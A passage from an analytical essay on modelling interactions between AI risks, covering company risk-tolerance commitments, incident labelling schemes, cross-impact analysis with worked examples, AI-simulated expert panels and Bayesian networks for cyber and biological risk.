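The scores for defining risk tolerance, the amount of risk a company is willing to accept, are more directly relevant. All twelve companies scored below 25%, and they often used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. A company that hasn't said how much cyber risk it would accept can't easily say how much cyber and biological risk it would accept together. Even a team that understood perfectly how the risks interact would have no stated limit to compare its estimate with.

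One practice that Stelling and colleagues look for in companies is pairing thresholds, so that if a model reaches a certain level of risk, a safeguard must reach a matching level of effectiveness. A company could base such a rule on two risks at once without much extra work. For example, it could promise stronger protection against theft for a model that does well on both hacking and biology tests than for one that does well on only one of them. The safety team would need to understand only the link between those two risks, not all 552 links.

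Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had committed to in writing by December 2025. They acknowledge that documents may not reflect actual practice. People at a company with a low score may still think about links between risks, but outsiders can't count on it.

### How researchers label incidents

Incident records should be a good place to look for risks that occur together, but the number of labels a coder can give each incident limits what researchers can find there.

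*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For each incident, coders had to choose only one of the Repository's 24 subdomains as "the primary risk". They could record several types of harm, such as physical injury and economic loss, but the results can't show two subdomains for the same incident.

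One of their rules for close calls requires the coder to record an attack on an AI system as a security vulnerability "even where data leaked as a consequence". The coder has found one risk leading to another but can't record the second. The Medicare portal breach, which fits at least five subdomains, would get a single label under this system.

Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about the type of risk that later materialised, and giving each incident a single label makes that comparison clear. Their main coder was an AI model, and its labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100 incidents. Coders can apply a scheme very consistently and still leave out every interaction between risks.

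*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, June 2026) describes a dataset that groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, each with one or more risk labels. Its breakdown gives the share of incidents in each of the most common subdomains, including lack of capability or robustness (20%) and cyberattacks and weapons (18%), but not how often two subdomains occur together.

| | Allmendinger and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
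|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1,901 | 54,386 |
| Risk subdomains per incident | One | One or more |
| Causes per incident | No separate label | One combined label for who or what caused it, whether on purpose, and when |
| Risks occurring together | The labels can't show it | The labels could show it, but the breakdown doesn't |

Anyone with the RiskNet data could count the pairs, but the count might not be reliable. Zhang and colleagues used an AI model to label the full set, and in tests it got about 6.6% of its yes-or-no decisions about subdomains wrong. The model makes 25 of these decisions for each incident, so it gets about 1.6 wrong on average, and many of the apparent pairs would be errors. It would be better to start with the 2,285 incidents whose labels human experts checked.

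Even perfect labels would miss some interactions, because both teams try to record separate events as separate incidents. If someone steals a model in March and someone else uses it for a cyberattack in May, a coder would probably record two incidents, with nothing in the labels to connect them. Counting pairs of labels within each incident would therefore miss the kind of link that critics worry about.

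RiskNet's set of incidents is also likely to miss gradual changes. To be included, a news report has to identify an actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and a time or place. In a sample of 2,000 AI news reports, 193 described an event in enough detail, while another 407 discussed AI risks more generally. Zhang and colleagues reasonably left out the general reports because they were trying to match articles about the same event. But a company's slow gain in power over several years may never appear in a report that qualifies.

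Some of the links survive, because Zhang and colleagues also extracted each event's cause, course and outcome from the news reports. A researcher could search those descriptions for chains of events. Companies that follow the EU Code also have to report the chain of events behind a serious incident, though to the authorities and not to the public. Both kinds of record describe how one event led to another, and that information is lost only when someone reduces them to labels.

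### Whether the categories are to blame

There is good evidence that interactions between risks often go unrecorded, but it is much harder to show that categories cause people to neglect them. One way to start is to check whether people who weren't working from an AI risk taxonomy also neglect interactions.

The investor warnings come close to this. US law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, and Allmendinger and colleagues applied the Repository's subdomains only afterwards. The companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as a chatbot giving false information, but for 2% of harms to society as a whole, including disinformation and the centralization of power. Of 40 incidents involving power centralization, 38 had no matching warning before or after the incident.

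The same companies showed both patterns. Alphabet, for example, had already disclosed the relevant risk for 66% of its system failures but for none of its harms to society. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is probably because harms to the public rarely cost the company anything. If they are right, people can neglect concentration of power for reasons unrelated to how they classify AI risks, and a taxonomy that includes it might help. However, this evidence concerns neglect of a single risk and doesn't show whether people also overlook the links between risks.

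The study also shows that categories can change an assessment's result. Using the 24 subdomains, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had failed to disclose the relevant risk in 50% of incidents. For the same incidents and filings, this fell to 42% when they used the Repository's seven broad domains, and to 26% when they accepted a warning about any AI harm. A regulator may well respond differently to a 50% failure rate than to a 26% one.

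That effect comes from how researchers count, though, while the critics' claim is about what people pay attention to. To test that claim directly, researchers could divide specialists randomly into three groups and give them all the same information about an AI model. One group would also get a list of separate risks, another would get the same list with a request to consider links between the risks, and the last would get no list. Everyone would then describe the most likely routes to a catastrophe and choose safeguards.

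Suppose 40 of 100 people without a list described a link between hacking and biological risk, but only 20 of 100 people with the plain list did. That would be fairly strong evidence that the list caused the neglect. If 20 people in each of those two groups mentioned the link, the cause would be that such links are hard to think of, not the list. The answers from the group that was asked about links would show whether a prompt makes a difference.

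Getting people to mention more links between risks wouldn't necessarily improve their judgement. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). Leading researchers drew attention to remote risks of contamination and soon regretted it, because people lost sight of how hypothetical the dangers were in the public debate that followed. The experimenters should therefore include a few links that specialists already know to be weak, to check whether the prompt makes people worry about those too.

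## Cross-impact analysis

One way to stop specialists overlooking links between risks is to have them fill in a table with a cell for every pair. Each cell of this table, called a cross-impact matrix, records someone's judgement of how one event or state affects another. In cross-impact analysis, a computer then works out what the judgements imply together.

Supporters of the method accept that there is little data on how, say, restricting access to AI models affects biological risk. But a biosecurity specialist can probably tell whether restrictions would make an attack less likely, and roughly by how much, without picturing the whole system. Weimer-Jehle (2009) argues in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* that much of the knowledge about social and political systems is qualitative and held only by experts, yet these systems are often too interdependent for anyone to work out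 intuitively how they will behave. The method therefore asks experts to judge how each factor affects each of the others, and uses a computer to combine their judgments.

### Gordon and Hayward's probabilistic method

Cross-impact analysis began as *Future*, a card game that the forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the mid-1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. According to *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994), each card showed a possible future event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events.

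In 1968, Gordon and Hayward wrote a program that played much the same game many times and counted how often each event happened. In the version Gordon later described, the steps are:

1. Analysts choose the events, usually between 10 and 40.
2. Experts estimate the probability that each event will happen by some date.
3. For every ordered pair, experts estimate what the probability of one event would become if the other happened.
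4. The computer picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether it happens.
5. The computer adjusts the probabilities of the other events.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has decided every event, which completes one run.
7. After many runs, the computer takes the share of runs in which an event happened as that event's new probability.

The 1968 program scored each effect from −10 to +10 and changed the other events' probabilities only when an event happened. Gordon's later version uses odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) and also adjusts these probabilities when an event doesn't happen.

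Gordon illustrates the arithmetic with unnamed events. Suppose the first is the theft of a dangerous AI model, with a probability of 25%, and the second is a wave of serious cyberattacks, with a probability of 40%. In Gordon's matrix, the attacks raise the probability of theft to 60%, which raises its odds from 0.33 to 1.5, a factor of 4.5. In any run where the attacks happen before the computer determines whether the theft occurs, the computer multiplies the odds of theft by that factor.

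The experts' answers also imply how likely theft is without the attacks. The overall 25% has to be an average over runs with and without them:

25% = (40% × 60%) + (60% × *x*), so *x* ≈ 1.7%

An expert who gave the first three numbers has therefore implied that thefts almost never happen without a wave of attacks. They may not have meant this, and seeing the 1.7% gives them a chance to change one of their answers. Gordon considers this kind of learning one of the main benefits of the method.

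Once the matrix is complete, analysts can test a policy by setting one event's probability to 100% and running the program again. In Gordon's example about the chemical industry, making government intervention certain raises the chance of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to only 29%, although the matrix puts that chance at 40% if governments intervene. This happens because the program processes events in random order. In about half the runs, the outcome for returns is settled before the intervention is processed, so the result is close to the average of 20% and 40%. Most of Gordon's other test results also fall about halfway between the original and conditional probabilities. Analysts using this method to estimate the effect of restricting an AI model should therefore process the restriction first in every run, or they will see only about half of its direct effect.

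The probabilities in step 2 can also be read in two ways. An expert who puts theft at 25% may already be allowing for the chance of a wave of attacks, or may be imagining a world without one. In the first case, the simulation mostly checks whether the expert's answers are consistent. In the second, it produces new probabilities that include the links. Analysts who confuse the two will count the effect of the attacks twice, as with the flood and blackout estimates.

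### Probabilities that contradict each other

Experts can easily give answers that no set of probabilities could satisfy. Gordon's check is that the probability of event 1 given event 2 has to lie within these limits:

[P(1) + P(2) − 1] / P(2) ≤ P(1 given 2) ≤ P(1) / P(2)

If event 1 has a probability of 50% and event 2 has a probability of 60%, the probability of event 1 given that event 2 occurs must be between 17% and 83%. It cannot be zero, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, so the events must sometimes occur together.

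This check is much weaker for rare events. Saeri and colleagues' survey gives average estimates of 21% for a catastrophe from cyberattacks and weapons and 18% for one from power centralization. An expert who accepted those averages could put the probability of the second given the first anywhere from zero to 86% and still pass the check. For two catastrophes with a probability of 5% each, any conditional probability would pass.

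A stricter check is that P(1 given 2) × P(2) should equal P(2 given 1) × P(1), because both products give the chance that both events happen. Gordon's illustration fails this check. Starting from the attacks, the chance of both is 60% × 40% = 24%. Starting from the theft, which raises the chance of attacks to 50%, it is 50% × 25% = 12.5%. Each answer is within Gordon's limits, so his check doesn't catch the contradiction. A simulation of these two events alone would give 24% in runs where the attacks come first, 12.5% in runs where the theft comes first, and about 18% overall.

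The best reply is that the experts may have been judging causal effects rather than ordinary conditional probabilities. The effect of an attack on the chance of a later theft need not match the effect of a theft on the chance of later attacks. I think this reply works, but it means that Gordon's limits don't strictly apply either. It also means that analysts have to tell experts which question they are answering. Learning that a model has been stolen might make someone more worried about cyberattacks because the theft suggests that security is poor, even if it would cause no attacks.

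### Weimer-Jehle's cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle's method, cross-impact balances, avoids these contradictions by not using probabilities. He developed it in 2001 and published it in 2006. Analysts choose factors and give each one a few possible states, such as "open" and "restricted" for access to AI models. Experts then score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from −3 to +3.

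A scenario consists of one state for every factor. To find how strongly a scenario supports a particular state, the analyst adds up the scores that the state receives from the rest of the scenario. For state *l* of factor *j*, this impact score is:

θⱼ(*l*) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, *l*)

Here zᵢ is the state of factor *i* in the scenario, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, *l*) is the score that zᵢ gives to state *l* of factor *j*. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor *j* and every state *l* of that factor:

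θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(*l*)

In other words, no factor has an alternative state with more support than its present one. A tie counts as consistent.

Weimer-Jehle gives an example in which five people influence each other's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, so there are 3⁵ = 243 scenarios, of which only two are consistent. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both. Neither influences the other directly, but Helen influences them both. The method can therefore reveal a connection that no one entered in the matrix.

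If a scenario isn't consistent, the analyst can move every factor to its best-supported state, recalculate the scores and repeat. This eventually leads to a consistent scenario or a cycle.

### A worked example with cyberattacks, model access and biological risk

Suppose experts give the following invented scores. Each score also applies to the opposite state with its sign reversed, so "open +1" means that restricted access gets −1.

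| If this is the case | Effect on cyberattacks | Effect on model access | Effect on biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained cyberattacks | – | Open +1 | Low +1 |
| Widespread cyberattacks | – | Restricted +2 | High +1 |
| Open access | Widespread +2 | – | High +2 |
| Restricted access | Contained +2 | – | Low +2 |
| Low biological risk | 0 | Open +1 | – |
| High biological risk | 0 | Restricted +2 | – |

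We can start from a fairly calm world with contained attacks, open access and low biological risk. Widespread attacks get +2 from open access, so attacks become widespread. Open access gets +1 from contained attacks and +1 from low biological risk, so access stays open. High biological risk gets +2 from open access and −1 from contained attacks, for a total of +1, so biological risk becomes high.

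The next table shows what happens if all three factors keep changing simultaneously. A negative score means that the opposite state has more support.

| Present scenario | Widespread attacks | Restricted access | High biological risk | Next scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained, open, low | +2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 + 2 = +1 | Widespread, open, high |
| Widespread, open, high | +2 | +2 + 2 = +4 | +1 + 2 = +3 | Widespread, restricted, high |
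| Widespread, restricted, high | −2 | +2 + 2 = +4 | +1 − 2 = −1 | Contained, restricted, low |
| Contained, restricted, low | −2 | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 − 2 = −3 | Contained, open, low |

The system returns to its starting point after four steps. Open access leads to attacks and biological danger, which lead governments or companies to restrict access. The danger then passes, and people open access up again. The four scenarios missing from the table all join this cycle after one step, so no scenario is consistent.

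Now suppose another expert thinks that calm does nothing to reopen access. This expert changes two scores to zero: the +1 that contained attacks give to open access, and the +1 that low biological risk gives to it. In the scenario with contained attacks, restricted access and low biological risk, the scores become:

- cyberattacks: contained +2, widespread −2
- model access: open 0, restricted 0
- biological risk: low +1 + 2 = +3, high −3

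Cyberattacks and biological risk are in their best-supported states, and restricted access is tied for best-supported. Ties count as consistent, so this scenario is now consistent, and no other is. If tied factors keep their current states, access stays restricted permanently.

The two experts agree about what AI access does to cyberattacks and biological risk. They differ only about whether people relax restrictions once the danger has passed. A biosecurity team and a cybersecurity team working separately could both do excellent work without ever discussing that question. The US government lifted its 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models after 19 days, which is some evidence for the first expert's view, but one case can't settle how a longer emergency would end.

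The permanent restrictions depend on an exact tie. Weimer-Jehle calls a scenario like this "marginally" consistent. If either score were even slightly above zero, the cycle would return. If restrictions created some support for themselves, for example by giving an enforcement agency a reason to defend its budget, the scenario would be consistent without a tie.

The cycle isn't a timetable either, because it assumes that all three factors change at the same speed. If only the factor under the most pressure changes at each step, the original scores produce a cycle of six scenarios instead of four. Weimer-Jehle finds that the choice of updating rule never affects which scenarios are consistent but can affect the cycles.

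### Whether the scores are arbitrary

A probability of 60% has a definite meaning, but it is hard to say what makes an effect +2 rather than +1. Some of this arbitrariness is harmless, since multiplying every score by ten would leave the same scenarios consistent. Weimer-Jehle also proves that an analyst can add the same number to all the scores that one state gives to the states of another factor without changing any result. The strength of the effects relative to each other can still matter.

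In the worked example, no scenario is consistent, and replacing every non-zero score with another of the same sign would not change that. A consistent scenario with open access would need widespread attacks. Open access and widespread attacks both raise biological risk, but widespread attacks and high biological risk both favour restrictions, which is inconsistent with open access. If access is restricted, the same reasoning leads to contained attacks, low biological risk and pressure to reopen access. The relative strength of the effects does not matter because no two of them pull in opposite directions in either case.

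In most matrices, some effects will conflict. The analyst then has to subtract one expert's score from another's, as though a cyber specialist's +2 and a biologist's +2 were amounts of the same thing. A sensible response is to change the doubtful scores and see whether the result changes. Gordon recommends this for probabilities as well, and suggests that analysts put more effort into the judgements that affect the result. This test won't help if all the experts are wrong about the direction of an effect.

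### What consistent scenarios leave out

Risk assessors in fields like nuclear safety usually want an estimate that may be too high but won't be too low. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022) argue in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment* that cross-impact balances can't guarantee such an estimate, because an analyst who keeps only the consistent scenarios ignores the risk in all the others. In an example from Weimer-Jehle's 2006 paper, only 3 of 324 scenarios were consistent. Salo and colleagues constructed matrices that had no consistent scenarios.

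In the second version of the worked example, the only consistent scenario is a safe one, in which attacks are contained and biological risk is low. But a world that starts with open access goes through widespread attacks and high biological risk before reaching that scenario, so reporting only the final one would leave out both.

Defenders can reply that analysts can also examine the steps before the final scenario. Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, measures how inconsistent each step is by subtracting the score of a factor's best alternative state from the score of its present state. In the worked example, the gap is largest when attacks are widespread, biological risk is high and access is still open. Open access then scores −4 and restricted access scores +4, so the gap is −8. A planner might take this as the point where restrictions are most likely to arrive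 quickly, and perhaps with little thought.

Ross describes the approach as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and warns that the share of simulated runs ending in some outcome isn't the probability of that outcome. Salo and colleagues accept that analysts can deliberately add dangerous but inconsistent scenarios. They object that without probabilities, analysts have no theory for deciding when they have added enough.

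They propose going back to probabilities but asking an easier question: how many times more likely does one outcome become if we know that another has happened? The answer is a ratio:

P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

A ratio of 1 means the two outcomes are independent. For the survey's two catastrophes, a ratio of 2 would raise the chance of both happening from about 4% to about 8%. The ratio is the same in both directions, which halves the number of questions and removes the contradiction in Gordon's illustration. But it doesn't show which outcome causes the other, so a company can't use it to predict what restricting a model would do.

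Experts can also give a range instead of a single number. Before each new answer, the computer works out which values would fit the earlier ones, so the expert can't contradict them. It then searches all the probability distributions that fit the answers and finds the highest possible risk.

Salo and colleagues tried this on a nuclear waste repository at Dessel in Belgium, using data from an earlier model of the site. Nine uncertain factors, such as earthquakes and cracks, combined to make 1,152 scenarios. For each scenario, they had an estimate of the chance that people would receive a radiation dose above a safety threshold. They then calculated an upper limit on the overall chance in three stages.

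| What the calculation included | Upper limit on the chance of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|
| Probabilities for each factor separately | 57.6% |
| The same, plus how strongly the linked factors affect each other | 57.1% |
| The same, plus the near-independence of six factors | 42.7% |

These figures illustrate the method and don't assess the repository's safety. Information about the strength of the links hardly changed the limit, but information about which factors were almost unrelated lowered it by more than 14 percentage points. That final stage added a lot of information at once, because the six factors make 15 pairs.

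If AI risks behaved similarly, experts might contribute more by ruling out links than by scoring the ones they already suspect. But where general capability is a common cause of two risks, experts could probably rule out a link between them only for a given level of capability.

### Effects that need three factors

Neither Gordon's method nor Weimer-Jehle's basic one can represent an effect that depends on a combination of events. Suppose a wave of cyberattacks multiplies the odds of a model being stolen by 4.5, and a disloyal employee does the same. If the probability of theft starts at 25%, either one alone raises it to 60%, and both together raise it to 87%.

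Multiplying the effects might be right, but it could be wrong in two ways. If the attackers and the employee would each steal the same password, the second event adds almost nothing to the first. If a thief needs both a way into the network and someone inside the building, neither event matters much alone. The pairwise answers in the first case would be the same as if the effects did multiply. Gordon acknowledges that important interactions may involve three or more events, and that asking about them would enormously increase the work of collecting judgements.

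Analysts can add the few combinations that seem important and ignore the rest. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026), a study of Germany's energy transition, includes a threshold rule for one such combination. Fast permitting has a score for how much it helps to strengthen the electricity grid, and the rule adds 1 to that score if public acceptance is also high. An AI risk matrix could include a similar rule under which a stolen model raises biological risk much more if the thief has a laboratory.

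Another option is to make the combination a separate factor, such as "a group with both the model and a laboratory". Weimer-Jehle proves that cross-impact balances are equivalent to a universal computer, so a big enough matrix could represent practically any interaction. But someone still has to think of the combination before adding it to the matrix.

### Proposals and uses for AI

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed ten techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and considered how companies trying to build human-level AI could use them. They "encourage" these companies to use cross-impact analysis before especially important decisions, such as releasing a new model. This is the weakest of their three levels of support. They "recommend" causal mapping, a simpler technique, and "strongly recommend" risk taxonomies.

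Their main example is about competition. A company planning its strategy for the next few years would list events such as rivals releasing models, existing companies raising money and new companies being founded. Experts would estimate the probability of each event, alone and given each of the others. The company could then test how releasing its own model would change the probabilities of the other events. This would be useful because people often claim that one release provokes another, and a company that expected to speed up its rivals might decide to wait.

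Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with the company's own staff and existing software, and asking for probabilities instead of scores. They found no empirical studies of how accurate cross-impact analysis is. They also warn that simulations concentrate on likely scenarios and may neglect extreme ones. For example, if two independent catastrophes each have a 1% chance, both will happen in only about one in 10,000 runs. An analyst interested in that combination should set the probability of one catastrophe to 100% and run the simulation again.

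Gordon and Weimer-Jehle both ask experts about effects when they use cross-impact analysis. This makes the method less distinct from causal mapping than some descriptions suggest, in which cross-impact analysis finds correlations and causal mapping finds causes. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to ask about effects, because it wants to know what its decision would change.

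The closest thing to a direct application is by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*. According to Koessler and Schuett, they used cross-impact analysis to generate scenarios for how AI might develop around the world and found four clusters:

- slow progress, with AI spreading widely among protectionist and isolated countries
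- moderate progress by several leading developers, with power moving from states to AI companies
- moderate progress, with many less capable systems spreading through different parts of the economy
- fast, centralized progress that begins in a non-Western country

Each cluster implies different risks, so planners have a reason to prepare for more than one future. The second cluster is directly about concentration of power. But the study starts from the conditions under which AI develops and then considers the risks in each case. It doesn't show how a cyberattack would change biological risk, or how either would change who holds power.

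Nobody seems to have published a cross-impact matrix whose rows and columns are AI risks such as these. *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart institute where Weimer-Jehle developed his method, lists energy, climate and sustainability as typical fields. The closest work may be in research on polycrisis, where Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains how to treat each global system as a factor and each of its possible future configurations as a state.

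### The burden on experts and AI-simulated panels

There may be no AI risk matrix partly because making one takes so much work. Gordon points out that 10 events require 90 conditional probabilities and 40 events require 1,560, and warns that the task is tedious. Cross-impact balances can require even more judgements, because experts score every combination of states. If each of the Repository's 24 subdomains had three states, such as low, medium and high, the matrix would have 552 × 9 = 4,968 cells. Experts could leave many of them at zero, and a team could divide up the rest. But few people know enough about both cyberattacks and biological risk to score a cell linking them.

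Ross and Ross tried replacing the experts with a language model. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to simulate a panel of five specialists on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society, and the European and global context. They instructed the simulated experts to criticize each other and not to agree too quickly, but required them to reach a consensus on every item.

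The panel chose 15 factors with three states each, which makes 1,890 cells. It gave every cell a score and a confidence level from 1 to 5. The researchers used the confidence levels to vary the scores, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the most confident judgements and 1.5 for the least, and increased the spread for later years. They then ran 10,000 simulations of 2025 to 2050 in five-year steps, adding random shocks.

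Over the simulated period, a growing share of runs reached emissions in line with net zero. A second simulated panel of ten stakeholders, including industry, trade unions and environmental groups, compared four of the pathways and picked one. In that pathway, Germany gets close to net zero with a limited role for hydrogen, and climate policy becomes much stricter in 2045. A third panel turned the result into numbers for energy models.

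This result supports only limited conclusions. The stricter policy in 2045 came from a random draw, because the panel had decided that policy could change independently of the cross-impact scores. Ross and Ross also told the stakeholder panel to prefer pathways that reached net zero, so the panel's choice of one isn't evidence that such a pathway is likely. They report no comparison with human experts, and they acknowledge that a scenario can satisfy Weimer-Jehle's consistency rule without making a believable story.

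The experiment shows that a language model can fill in a large matrix and give reasons for its answers. A company could run the procedure with several different models and ask human experts to concentrate on the cells where the answers differ. That seems more useful than accepting one simulated consensus, because all five specialists were the same model and probably share its mistakes. A developer would also need to be careful about using its own model to judge how dangerous it would be to release that model, because the answers could be biased towards release.

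Ross and Ross kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words so that people could check the reasoning behind each judgement. Someone would need nearly 17 hours to read them all at 250 words a minute, which is still far less time than a human panel would need.

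## Bayesian networks

The ratio that Salo and colleagues ask experts for can show that two catastrophes tend to happen together but not why, which matters to anyone deciding what to prevent. Supporters of Bayesian networks therefore want analysts to commit to an explanation by writing each interaction as a conditional probability in an explicit causal model.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, or nodes, joined by one-way arrows. Each node has a few possible states, such as "yes" and "no". The node at the start of an arrow is a "parent" of the node at its end, and in a causal network the parent directly influences that node. Every node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for each combination of its parents' states. A node without parents needs only one set of probabilities.

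To find the probability of a complete outcome, the analyst takes the matching entry from each node's table and multiplies them:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents)

This relies on the assumption that, once we know the states of a node's parents, we can learn more about it only from nodes further down the arrows, such as its effects.

The assumption greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. Suppose general AI capability is the only parent of each of the Repository's 24 subdomains, and every node is yes-or-no. The network then needs 49 probabilities: one for capability and two for each subdomain. Without any assumptions, describing the same 25 variables would take 2²⁵ − 1 probabilities, or more than 33 million.

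The network needs fewer probabilities because it assumes that no subdomain directly affects another. Each missing arrow encodes that assumption, so an analyst who never thought of the link between cyberattacks and biological risk will have ruled out a direct effect by accident. A Bayesian network can therefore hide an interaction just as a taxonomy can, while looking more rigorous.

### One cause, two harms

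The two specialists who gave separate answers for each level of AI capability were in effect using a very small Bayesian network. Suppose this time that there is a 20% chance of a jump in general AI capability. A cyber catastrophe and a biological catastrophe each have a 40% chance if the jump happens and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. These numbers are invented. Arrows run from the jump to each catastrophe, but not between the catastrophes. Each then has an overall probability of 10%:

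(20% × 40%) + (80% × 2.5%) = 8% + 2% = 10%

The chance of both is:

(20% × 40% × 40%) + (80% × 2.5% × 2.5%) = 3.2% + 0.05% = 3.25%

That is more than three times the 1% that independence would imply.

The network can also take in news. Suppose a cyber catastrophe happens before anyone knows whether there has been a capability jump. Of the 10% chance of a cyber catastrophe, 8 points came from cases with a jump, so the probability of a jump rises from 20% to 80%. The estimate for a biological catastrophe then rises from 10% to 32.5%:

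(80% × 40%) + (20% × 2.5%) = 32.5%

If researchers had already confirmed the jump in capability, the biological estimate would be 40% with or without the cyber catastrophe, because the catastrophe would add no information about capability.

The absence of a cyber catastrophe is also evidence. If the forecast period ends without one, the probability that there was a jump falls to about 13%, and the probability of a biological catastrophe falls to 7.5%.

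### Observing and intervening

If defenders fix so many software flaws that a cyber catastrophe becomes impossible, the biological risk stays at 10%. The 7.5% figure depended on treating the absence of a cyber catastrophe as a sign that AI hadn't become much more capable. After the fixes, there would be no cyber catastrophe however capable AI became, so its absence is no longer a sign of AI's capability.

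The analyst represents an intervention by deleting the arrows leading into a node and setting its state. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalized Bayesian networks, writes the resulting probability with a "do", as in P(biological catastrophe given do(no cyber catastrophe)), to distinguish it from an ordinary conditional probability.

Preventing the cyber catastrophe is still worthwhile, because it removes a 10% risk and makes it impossible for both catastrophes to happen. But a single measure can lower both risks only by acting on their common cause. Halving the chance of a jump would lower each risk to 6.25% and the chance of both to about 1.7%.

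A different network can fit the same figures. Suppose there is no common cause and cyber catastrophes can lead directly to biological ones, perhaps by exposing dangerous research. A cyber catastrophe has a 10% chance, and a biological one has a 32.5% chance if a cyber catastrophe has occurred and a 7.5% chance if it hasn't.

| | A capability jump causes both | The cyber catastrophe causes the biological one |
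|---|---|---|
| Chance of both catastrophes | 3.25% | 3.25% |
| Biological risk if we learn of a cyber catastrophe | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Biological risk if we learn there was none | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Biological risk if someone prevents the cyber catastrophe | 10% | 7.5% |

As with counts of incident labels, we couldn't distinguish these networks even with a perfect record of how often the two catastrophes happened. The networks differ only in what they imply prevention would achieve. Two experts could therefore agree on every figure in a survey and still recommend different safeguards. To settle the disagreement, they would need data on capability as well, or an experiment, or good knowledge of the mechanism. Both causes could also operate at once, in which case the network needs all three arrows.

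### Jackson and colleagues' threshold network

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to decide when AI makes cyber risk intolerable. Like Stelling and colleagues, they find the wording of companies' safety frameworks too vague, and they also object that most of the limits are yes-or-no. A network could instead give the probability that the risk has crossed a threshold and update it as evidence arrives.

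They start from a threshold written in words. It is crossed, roughly, when AI has changed attackers' methods so much that defences can't keep up, or when the threat has shifted dramatically. They then break this into measurable variables. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to obtain a password or get the victim to open a harmful file. Some nodes describe the attack, such as how well an AI system writes and how much AI has increased the volume of phishing. Others describe defences, such as email filters. The final node is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

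The numbers would come from many kinds of evidence:

- tests of AI models, including attempts to get past their safeguards
- reports on what attackers are doing and what criminal tools cost
- records of past attacks
- studies of how people respond to phishing and to training
- expert judgement where the data run out

Some of this evidence points in opposite directions. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of people clicked on a link in a phishing email that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. A Bayesian network can include both results, whereas a test of attacking ability alone would capture only the first.

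Jackson and colleagues suggest combining an expert's opinion with data by treating the opinion as if it came from a small imaginary dataset. Suppose an expert puts the click rate at 30%, and the analyst gives this the weight of 20 emails, or 6 clicks. If a real trial then finds 54 clicks in 100 emails, the combined estimate is 60 clicks in 120, or 50%. With a weight of 200 emails, the estimate would be only 38%, so the choice of weight can matter as much as the opinion itself.

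The main output is the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. Analysts could also work backwards from a bad outcome to its likely causes, or change one node at a time to see which affects the risk most. A company might learn, for example, that better email filters would lower the risk more than a small reduction in a model's writing ability.

For now, this is a proposal with an illustrative diagram. Jackson and colleagues describe their networks as "toy" models and acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn an AI model's test results into probabilities. They also note that security companies, which publish much of the evidence, may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Even with a perfect network, people would still have to decide how much risk society should tolerate.

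### Attack paths and annual losses

A group based mainly at the organization SaferAI has gone further with numbers but uses a simpler structure. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that analysts should first describe how a hazard leads to harm, step by step, and then estimate the likelihood and severity of that route. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn this into a procedure. For a given type of attack, the expected yearly loss is:

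number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances at each step, because the attacker has to complete every one. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, an attack has five steps, and each step has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. About 3.1% of attempts succeed (0.5⁵). If each successful attack causes $1 million in losses, the expected loss is about $31 million a year. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the expected loss rises to about $78 million, even if AI attracts no new attackers.

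The steps can also share a cause. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to give attackers a 70% chance of success at every step or a 30% chance at every step. The average for each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five is now about 8.5%, because a system that helps with one step probably helps with the rest. Multiplying the averages would understate the risk by almost two-thirds.

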